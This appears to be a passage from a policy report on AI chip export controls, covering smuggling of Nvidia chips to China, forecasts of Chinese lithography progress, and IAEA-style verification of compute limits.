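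Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on AI servers, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest criminal case. Some of the servers were probably ordinary ones, which would make this figure too high, but it also covers only one smuggling route.

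The newest estimate, in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is higher. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about a kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million chips, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The newer figure covers most of another year and relies partly on private data, so it may not conflict with Epoch's.

Even at the middle estimate, smuggling would be a serious failure for a stock limit. A developer with 660,000 H100s in one place could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 44 days. But the smuggled chips belong to many owners, so no single Chinese developer is likely to control close to that number.

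### Where the controls leaked

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Their share of all diverted chips is probably lower, because large schemes are easier to detect than small ones. In one of the cases, US prosecutors charged several people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with sending about $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia that passed many of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in the spring of 2025. The accused have not yet stood trial.

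According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the servers reportedly went to a company in Bangkok and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. An inspector could have noticed the problem by comparing chip orders with electricity supply, without visiting any sites.

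The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But two data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. A year after the audit, outsiders still could not tell whether the other 50,000 or so chips were missing, even though the case involved only one seller and one buyer, and the seller had the serial numbers.

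Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's chips were being smuggled into China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. He had learned of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and described new tracking software and a new chief compliance officer.

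Huang had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the structure of the industry partly supports him. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and often does not deal with the final user. A government can easily stop Nvidia from selling to a named Chinese company, but following the chips through several later sales is much harder because the government has to watch many firms instead of one.

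Controls on earlier stages of chip production have worked better. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, restrictions on equipment have kept China's SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation. Lithography machines are harder to smuggle than chips because they are large, few in number and dependent on their makers for service. But a dominant supplier can be deceived. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying it. Because TSMC made the chips in its own fabs, inspectors could have counted them correctly from its records but would have been misled about who was buying them.

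In January 2025, the United States required chip factories to presume that advanced chips from unapproved designers are restricted. Taiwan has considered going further. James (2026) reported in *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* that in June 2026 its government was considering rules that would cover all of China instead of only blacklisted firms, and would let prosecutors treat the diversion of AI servers as a crime. This would matter a great deal for enforcement because TSMC and many of the server makers are Taiwanese, and prosecutors in Taipei can search their offices and question their staff, which American officials cannot do.

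### Chips rented from abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if the chips' owner was not Chinese. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies this way. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

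A control on where chips go therefore does not limit training. Renting would matter less under a stock limit that applied to every country, since the chips would count wherever they were. A run cap would have to cover rented chips from the start, whereas the US government took four years to cover them.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is headquartered in the United States. As under the Diffusion Rule, the US government is relying on American cloud companies to operate in countries where it distrusts other buyers.

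Suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not fill existing orders. When the US government chose to act, a few companies were enough to stop the trade in new servers.

### Changes of policy in Washington

American policy has changed direction several times since 2022.

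| Date | US decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the best AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to slightly slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market | Tighter |
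| May 2025 | Withdraws the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restrictions | Looser |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 sales to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented chips and adds five countries | Tighter |

The largest loosening allowed sales to China of the H200, a chip with the H100's computing speed and more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the terms. Exporters had to certify that sales would not delay American orders and that total shipments to China would stay below half of equivalent US shipments. Buyers had to disclose who would use the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through an American laboratory so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

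Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would let Chinese companies buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. The Chinese government could also refuse imports, and this seems to explain much of the shortfall. Tang and Tran report that it approved imports selectively, sometimes requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as well, and warned companies against unnecessary foreign purchases.

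Pressure from companies can also affect enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials in charge. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies only on 23 November, after the press had exposed the case. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, directed and wrote the remote-access rule, according to the department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026).

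Carnegie predicted in 2025 that smuggling would shift whenever Washington restricted a new set of countries, perhaps to elsewhere in Asia or to Latin America. The US government included Brazil in the November rule, citing the risk of diversion, which suggests that Carnegie was right. A country-by-country approach also gives smugglers time between changes.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on AI infrastructure work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. The record on chip exports supports this. The United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, although Nvidia had become no easier or harder to regulate. A treaty would make such reversals harder, because other governments could object, but it would not rule them out. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, either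 the United States or China could still block decisions needed for enforcement.

### Whether using a chokepoint weakens it

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls on compute could drive their targets to build a separate supply chain. Huang and others in the technology industry make this argument against the current controls. They say Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips as long as they can buy them, and that blocking sales will lead those companies to replace the chips sooner.

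There is good evidence that Chinese chipmaking is growing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs, some of which can still buy foreign equipment. Chinese toolmakers are improving too, though that doesn't establish how soon they could replace ASML. CSIS says that the Chinese government used earlier US controls to justify large investments in the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

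Chinese companies are also winning customers at home. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) gives rough trade-press figures showing that Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025. But blocking the leading seller would lower its share even if its rivals made no more chips than before, so the drop is weak evidence of whether Chinese factories can supply what Nvidia no longer does.

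The second kind of evidence is demand for chips that no foreign government can control. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let someone track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. CSIS expects similar worries elsewhere, and compares them to those of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet partly because of US control over its software. It thinks buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may turn to chipmakers they consider neutral. So far this is mostly a forecast, and any such chipmaker would probably still need TSMC and one of the three memory makers.

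Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a target of its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later. After the controls were loosened, Tang and Tran found no sign that access to the H200 was slowing China's push to replace American technology, and the Chinese government's own limits on imports also suggest that the push is continuing. Still, the controls may have strengthened it. Once American supplies became unreliable, the government may have spent more on domestic chips and found Chinese companies more willing to buy them.

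The other reply is that the attempt has not yet produced many chips. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on which chips they include.

| What counts as China's, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners | 1.1 | just over 5% |
| Those, plus Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips | 1.8 | 9% |
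| ChinaTalk's total, which includes chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 14% |

The last row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. According to Epoch AI's newer count, based on customs records and Chinese production since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute is in China. The often-quoted 5% therefore understates what Chinese developers can use. Much of the difference is American chips, which is evidence of evasion rather than of an independent supply chain.

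*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. SMIC could make far more logic dies than Huawei now uses, so memory is probably the tighter limit. These figures show that Chinese companies have not yet built a supply chain that avoids the chokepoints. We don't know whether the controls have sped up that work, because we can't tell how fast China would have moved without them.

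Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030, which helps show how large the effect would have to be.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: access through American clouds | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
| Stricter: strong enforcement, no H200 sales | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

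Suppose that strict controls caused China's fast growth, and that looser ones would have kept its growth slow. The United States would then have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. Even if all this were true, strict controls would be no worse than loose ones by 2030, and they would have given the United States a larger lead in the years before.

Who made the chips matters more than the size of the American lead when a government is trying to enforce a limit on everyone. In the scenario with strict controls and fast growth, a much larger share of China's compute would come from Huawei and SMIC, whose chips do not appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records.

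## How soon an independent chip supply chain could appear

Huawei's AI chips still depend on Dutch lithography machines and, in many cases, Korean memory. If that dependence ended, enforcers of compute limits could no longer restrict Chinese chipmaking through foreign suppliers. Most new chip factories around the world would not help end it.

### New sites, new firms and a separate supply chain

Chipmaking can spread in three ways, only one of which removes the chokepoints. The simplest is for today's firms to build in more countries. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as Taiwan, and older types in Japan. This leaves the chokepoints in place, because TSMC still runs the Arizona fab, which uses ASML's machines and makes chips that need memory from the same three companies. Inspectors would have another site to visit, and a war over Taiwan would stop a smaller share of the world's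 chip production.

More firms can also learn to make advanced chips with ASML's machines. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC, and Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, plans to start mass production in 2027. If production spread among more firms, inspectors could no longer learn about nearly all advanced logic from one company, but they could still use ASML's delivery records to list every fab with EUV machines. The newest processes are also tying chipmakers more closely to ASML. According to TechInsights' *UV's Geopolitical Horizons*, Intel has begun using High-NA EUV, ASML's latest generation, for a high-volume product, and TSMC is working on it.

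An independent supply chain would have its own tools, memory and packaging. China is the only country trying to build all of these. In the United States, xLight is developing a light source for ASML's machines, and another start-up, Substrate, wants to replace those machines with X-ray lithography. If Substrate succeeded, ASML would lose its monopoly, but the new supplier would be subject to American law.

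Chinese companies have made more progress at some stages than at others. They supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share passed 40% for etching and film-deposition machines but was only 18% for lithography, mostly older types and tools for packaging. China is relatively strong in packaging, where firms such as JCET have decades of experience. How soon an independent supply chain could appear therefore depends mainly on lithography and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

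### Forecasting from ASML's history

The most detailed public forecast for lithography is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026. It gives dates for large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips with Chinese immersion DUV machines and of 5-nanometre chips with Chinese EUV machines.

The method assumes that China will need about as long as ASML and its customers did. One version looks at the whole industry. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production with immersion DUV 30 years later, in 2018. SMEE, for years China's leading lithography firm, started in 2002, so the same interval gives 2032. The other version compares individual machines. In 2025 SMIC was testing a prototype from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, which the forecasters judged to be about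 as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took another eight years to produce a machine capable of 7 nanometres, so this version gives 2033.

| Chinese milestone | Time the same step took outside China | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine to TSMC's 7 nm production | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine to TSMC's 7 nm production | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
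| 7 nm immersion DUV | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its first one capable of 7 nm | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | 23 years, from the first industry consortium to TSMC's 5 nm production | *Made in China 2025* plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | 23 years, as above | Start of Huawei's main effort, 2021 | 2044 |
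| 5 nm EUV | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | 14 years, from ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project's starting estimate is the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. The project says that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

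These dates are based on the history of one company and its customers, and the longer gaps may make them too late or too early. Chipmakers went through many generations of chips between 1988 and 2018, so the 30 years partly reflect how long they took to want 7-nanometre chips. China already wants them, which suggests an earlier date. But SMEE is a weak starting point, which suggests a later one. It sold about $50 million of its first DUV model before discontinuing it, and it has sold hardly any of its more advanced 90-nanometre machines, first built in 2011. Comparing individual machines avoids both problems but relies on press reports about secret prototypes.

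### Reasons for earlier or later dates

Chinese engineers know which approach to EUV lithography worked for ASML. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin, so a Chinese team can start with tin. Former ASML employees have joined China's EUV project, and people involved told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without those employees' knowledge. About 100 recent graduates on the project work on copying components. Hackers working for China have also broken into ASML several times.

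Funding and demand both favor an independent Chinese chip supply chain. China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase, and lithography is one of its stated targets. ASML's first EUV customers bought tens of machines a year, mostly to make phone chips. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese firms could want more than 100 a year because of AI.

AI may also speed up the engineering. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. Better simulation could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run others faster. The forecasters did not estimate this effect, which they call a large source of uncertainty. The dates in the table leave it out because ASML had no such help when it developed EUV. Engineers would still have to build parts and expose wafers, and better software would speed up that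 work less.

ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and some of the most important, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, led their fields before work on EUV began. Many of China's suppliers, by contrast, grew out of university projects, and one weak component can delay a whole machine. China also needs materials to use with the machines, and its suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

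Toolmakers also need customers who will test imperfect machines. ASML spent well over a decade on EUV before it was commercially useful, with investment from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. SMIC has less experience to offer, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. Export controls and a Chinese government rule that at least half the equipment for new fab capacity must be domestic now give them reasons to switch to domestic machines.

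### Machines announced since the forecast

*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, Reuters, July 2026) reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was leading production and had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The Information, which broke the story, said the manufacturer planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

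The news would make the June forecast only one year earlier. The AI Futures Project already expected Yuliangsheng to have by 2027 a machine like ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. If the 2026 machines are that good, counting forward from 2009 gives 2032 to 2035 for commercial 7-nanometre production.

Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about China's DUV machines. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that they expect high-volume production of immersion machines between about 2028 and 2031. They think China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade. Comparing patents on light sources and lasers, they placed China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, some 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines. A similar lag from 2026 would put Chinese mass production at about 2041, within the AI Futures Project's range.

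Chinese EUV work is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the company says that 90% of the source's parts are Chinese, but mass production is three to five years away. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts. A wafer needs a set dose of light, so each exposure at 15 watts would take about 40 times as long. A team in Harbin has reported about 100 watts with a different design.

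Such announcements deserve some scepticism. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Chinese local governments, universities and companies compete for recognition and funding from Beijing, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, said China may also want to persuade the United States that its restrictions are futile (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He had yet to hear of any mass production with a Chinese DUV machine announced years earlier.

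Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial machines from 2006, but its EUV machines were not used in commercial production until 2019.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV machines | by 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
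| AI Futures Project | Commercial 7 nm production with Chinese DUV machines | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese government target | Chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People involved in the EUV project | Chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Mass production of its EUV light source | 2029–2031 |
| UBS | EUV machines | unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | 2037–2044 |

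### From a working machine to 7-nanometre production

The new DUV machine reportedly prints features of the 28-nanometre generation in one exposure. Making 7-nanometre chips with it takes several exposures per layer, and each has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, because a small error that would not matter in a single exposure can ruin the chip. ASML's best immersion machines achieve an alignment accuracy, called overlay, of 2.5 nanometres.

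The extra exposures also take up machine time. As an illustration, each finished wafer might pass through an immersion machine 40 times. ASML's fastest model processes 330 wafers an hour, so if it ran 60% of the time it could handle about 3,600 finished wafers a month, and 20 of them could handle 71,000. Twenty machines with a third of the speed and half the running time would manage 12,000. Nobody has published the speed or overlay of the Chinese machines, so the figure of 20 machines is a poor guide to how many chips they could make.

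JP Morgan's analysts made a similar point after the July reports, stressing reliability across thousands of wafers. The first machines are going to chipmakers for testing. Many critical parts still come from Japan, whose government could restrict them. Late deliveries of parts have held 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. In November SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its own newer machines were Chinese (Digitimes, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026), but these appear to be older types of machine.

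The AI Futures Project would treat SMIC using many Chinese machines in ordinary production as a much stronger sign of progress than any announcement of a new model.

A government determined to evade a limit on AI compute may not need commercially competitive production, though. Unlike a company, it would not have to compete on cost, so it could accept slow machines and discard most of the chips it made. It could therefore have a usable supply chain some years before China is forecast to have a competitive one.

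### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese output at 80%, so all Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

That is 4.6% of the combined output of China and Nvidia. China's share of world production must be smaller because Google, Amazon and AMD also supply chips. If Google's chips made up a fifth of 2026 output, as they do of the existing stock, China's share would be under 4%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

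Because memory is the tighter limit, Epoch AI built up its estimate from each source of memory that Huawei could use:

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

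About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its own HBM came from.

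Logic dies are less of a constraint, even though many are defective. The chance that a die has a defect rises steeply with its size. In Epoch AI's example, a process that gets 70% good dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would get only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die. By the same arithmetic, Huawei's move from dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950 would raise the share of good dies from 18% to 35%. A wafer would then yield around 25 working Ascend 950s, which use two dies each. The 1.07 million planned for 2026 would need about 43,000 wafers for the whole year, while SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity that year at 60,000 wafers a month.

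More Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would quickly raise Chinese AI chip output. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei's position relative to Nvidia hardly improves, because Nvidia is also growing.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (million H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 | under 4% |
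| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 | about 1% |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM equal to ten times the Chinese supply | about 11 | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI considers the smuggling scenario implausible because the HBM would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 scenario is also optimistic, because it assumes an 18-fold increase in the wafers that Chinese companies use for HBM.

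Chinese chip production could weaken a compute limit even if it remains small next to Nvidia's. A year's output of one million H100-equivalents would be enough, on paper, for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. The top of the 2030 range, 18 million, is almost as much computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Huawei's chips do less in practice than their rated speed suggests, mainly because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

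Huawei also hopes to get round its lack of EUV machines by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use this in AI chips from 2030, after several years of practice on phone chips. Stacking reduces the number of usable chips, since both layers have to work, but China can import most of the bonding tools without breaking export controls.

### Running on imported machines

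Chinese fabs can keep making AI chips with the lithography machines they already have. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. In 2024, Chinese customers bought about 70% of the immersion machines that ASML sold, according to a report cited by TrendForce. All of China's advanced chips are made with this ASML equipment.

The machines still need foreign parts and maintenance. Without ASML's routine service, the fleet would deteriorate sharply within a year, according to the same report. Chinese fabs have prepared for a cutoff by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, so the decline might be slower.

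The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), a bill introduced in both chambers of the US Congress in April 2026, would test this. According to Tom's Hardware, it would ban selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, and servicing the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the United States could impose its own controls on their companies' equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which also reported a plan to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law. Negotiators had not settled the text in late November.

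The Dutch government opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner expressed serious concerns, according to the Chinese state media report *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily, 2026). Another Dutch minister said the bill would put European industry at a disadvantage, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). By 5 December Jetten was planning to appeal directly to Congress, according to *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026). ASML argues that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking.

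The Dutch also have limited time to use their influence. Their export licences cover immersion DUV machines, which UBS expects China to mass-produce within five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. EUV machines would remain out of China's reach for longer, but Chinese fabs have never had them and have learned to make AI chips without them.

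Maintenance could be as useful to inspectors as it is to chipmakers, because engineers who service a machine know where it is and can see how much the fab uses it. If the United States cut off all service, Chinese chip production would probably fall for a while, but ASML would lose regular contact with the fabs, which would replace its parts with ones from suppliers that foreign inspectors cannot question. Under a treaty that included China, governments could instead offer continued service in exchange for access to the fabs. That offer will be worth less to China once its own machines work well enough to replace ASML's.

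## Verification that does not depend on a few dominant firms

If more countries could make AI chips without ASML's machines or TSMC's packaging, an enforcer could no longer learn about most new chips from a few suppliers' records. Governments would need to gather evidence in other ways. They could send inspectors into every member country's fabs, track chipmaking machines and their spare parts, attach measuring devices to chips in data centers, and search for hidden sites from outside. Most of these proposals borrow methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites in many countries for decades.

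### Inspectors in every member's fabs

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes three ways a government could make AI chips secretly. The government could under-report what its declared machines produce, which meters on the production line should reveal. It could put undeclared machines in a declared fab, so inspectors would check the fab's purchases and compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms. Or it could build an undeclared fab. To find one, inspectors would need satellite images, suppliers' sales records and the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

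The number of known sites to inspect is manageable. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs in 2023, or fewer than 80 in total, while the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and Thiergart think fab inspections could start within a year if governments agreed to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and doing the same at 80 fabs would take 160 people. The real number would be higher, because fabs run day and night and inspectors would also have to cover memory and packaging plants.

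Inspectors must also know what the machines are printing, since phone chips and AI dies pass through the same equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes strict controls for factories that make guarantee processors, the security chips that would sit beside AI chips. Engineers would lock the manufacturing equipment to one approved design, and a representative of the international body would have to authorise any change. Testers would then image finished chips in great detail and compare them with the design. To get a sabotaged batch through, a government would have to tamper with several machines, steer the batch to a testing site it controlled, and hope that the final random sample missed it. These controls suit a factory with one product, but a commercial fab prints designs for many customers and would need a new authorisation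 whenever a customer changed a chip.

The cost of fab inspections should rise roughly in line with the number of fabs, and most governments could afford it. Reliability is a bigger worry, because one country that refuses access can supply everyone who wants to avoid inspection. If each producing country independently has a 95% chance of giving inspectors full access in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three producers and 60% with ten.

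### What uranium enrichment plants offer as a precedent

Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants concentrate that isotope, usually with centrifuges, to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant, which would make a fab the equivalent of a centrifuge factory.

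Under IAEA safeguards, a government declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the declaration by measuring material on site, comparing buildings with their plans and keeping cameras running between visits. Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

Material accounting, which inspectors use at uranium enrichment plants, would also work at a chip fab. The uranium that enters a plant has to match the product and waste that leave it, and inspectors could check a fab's blank wafers the same way. If a fab bought 10,000 wafers and could show 9,400 finished and 500 scrapped, 100 would be missing. Those could become 2,500 AI chips at about 25 working chips per wafer, which is roughly what Huawei's Ascend 950 seems to yield. Unlike uranium accounts, though, a balanced wafer count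 would not show how many of the finished wafers held AI dies.

An IAEA seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent it. Ansari argues that hardware for policing AI compute should meet the same standard, because a device that no government could ever break into is an unrealistic goal.

The IAEA's earlier agreements concentrated on declared facilities, and inspectors repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Many governments later accepted Additional Protocols, which make it much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared places, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failure under them. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the agency with exposing Iran's undeclared enrichment sites in the early 2000s. A fab inspectorate would therefore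 need the right to look beyond declared fabs from the start.

This kind of verification would also take time to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. Soviet objections to on-site inspections also held up arms control during the Cold War. If governments waited until several countries had independent chip supply chains, they could spend years negotiating access while those countries made chips that nobody counted.

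Other features of nuclear safeguards do not transfer to AI chips. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a data center has no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computation, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). AI chips are also spread through the civilian economy, where banks, universities, hospitals and film studios can all have good reasons to own them, whereas uranium sits in a small, heavily regulated industry. Scher and Thiergart add that a lost chip is hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

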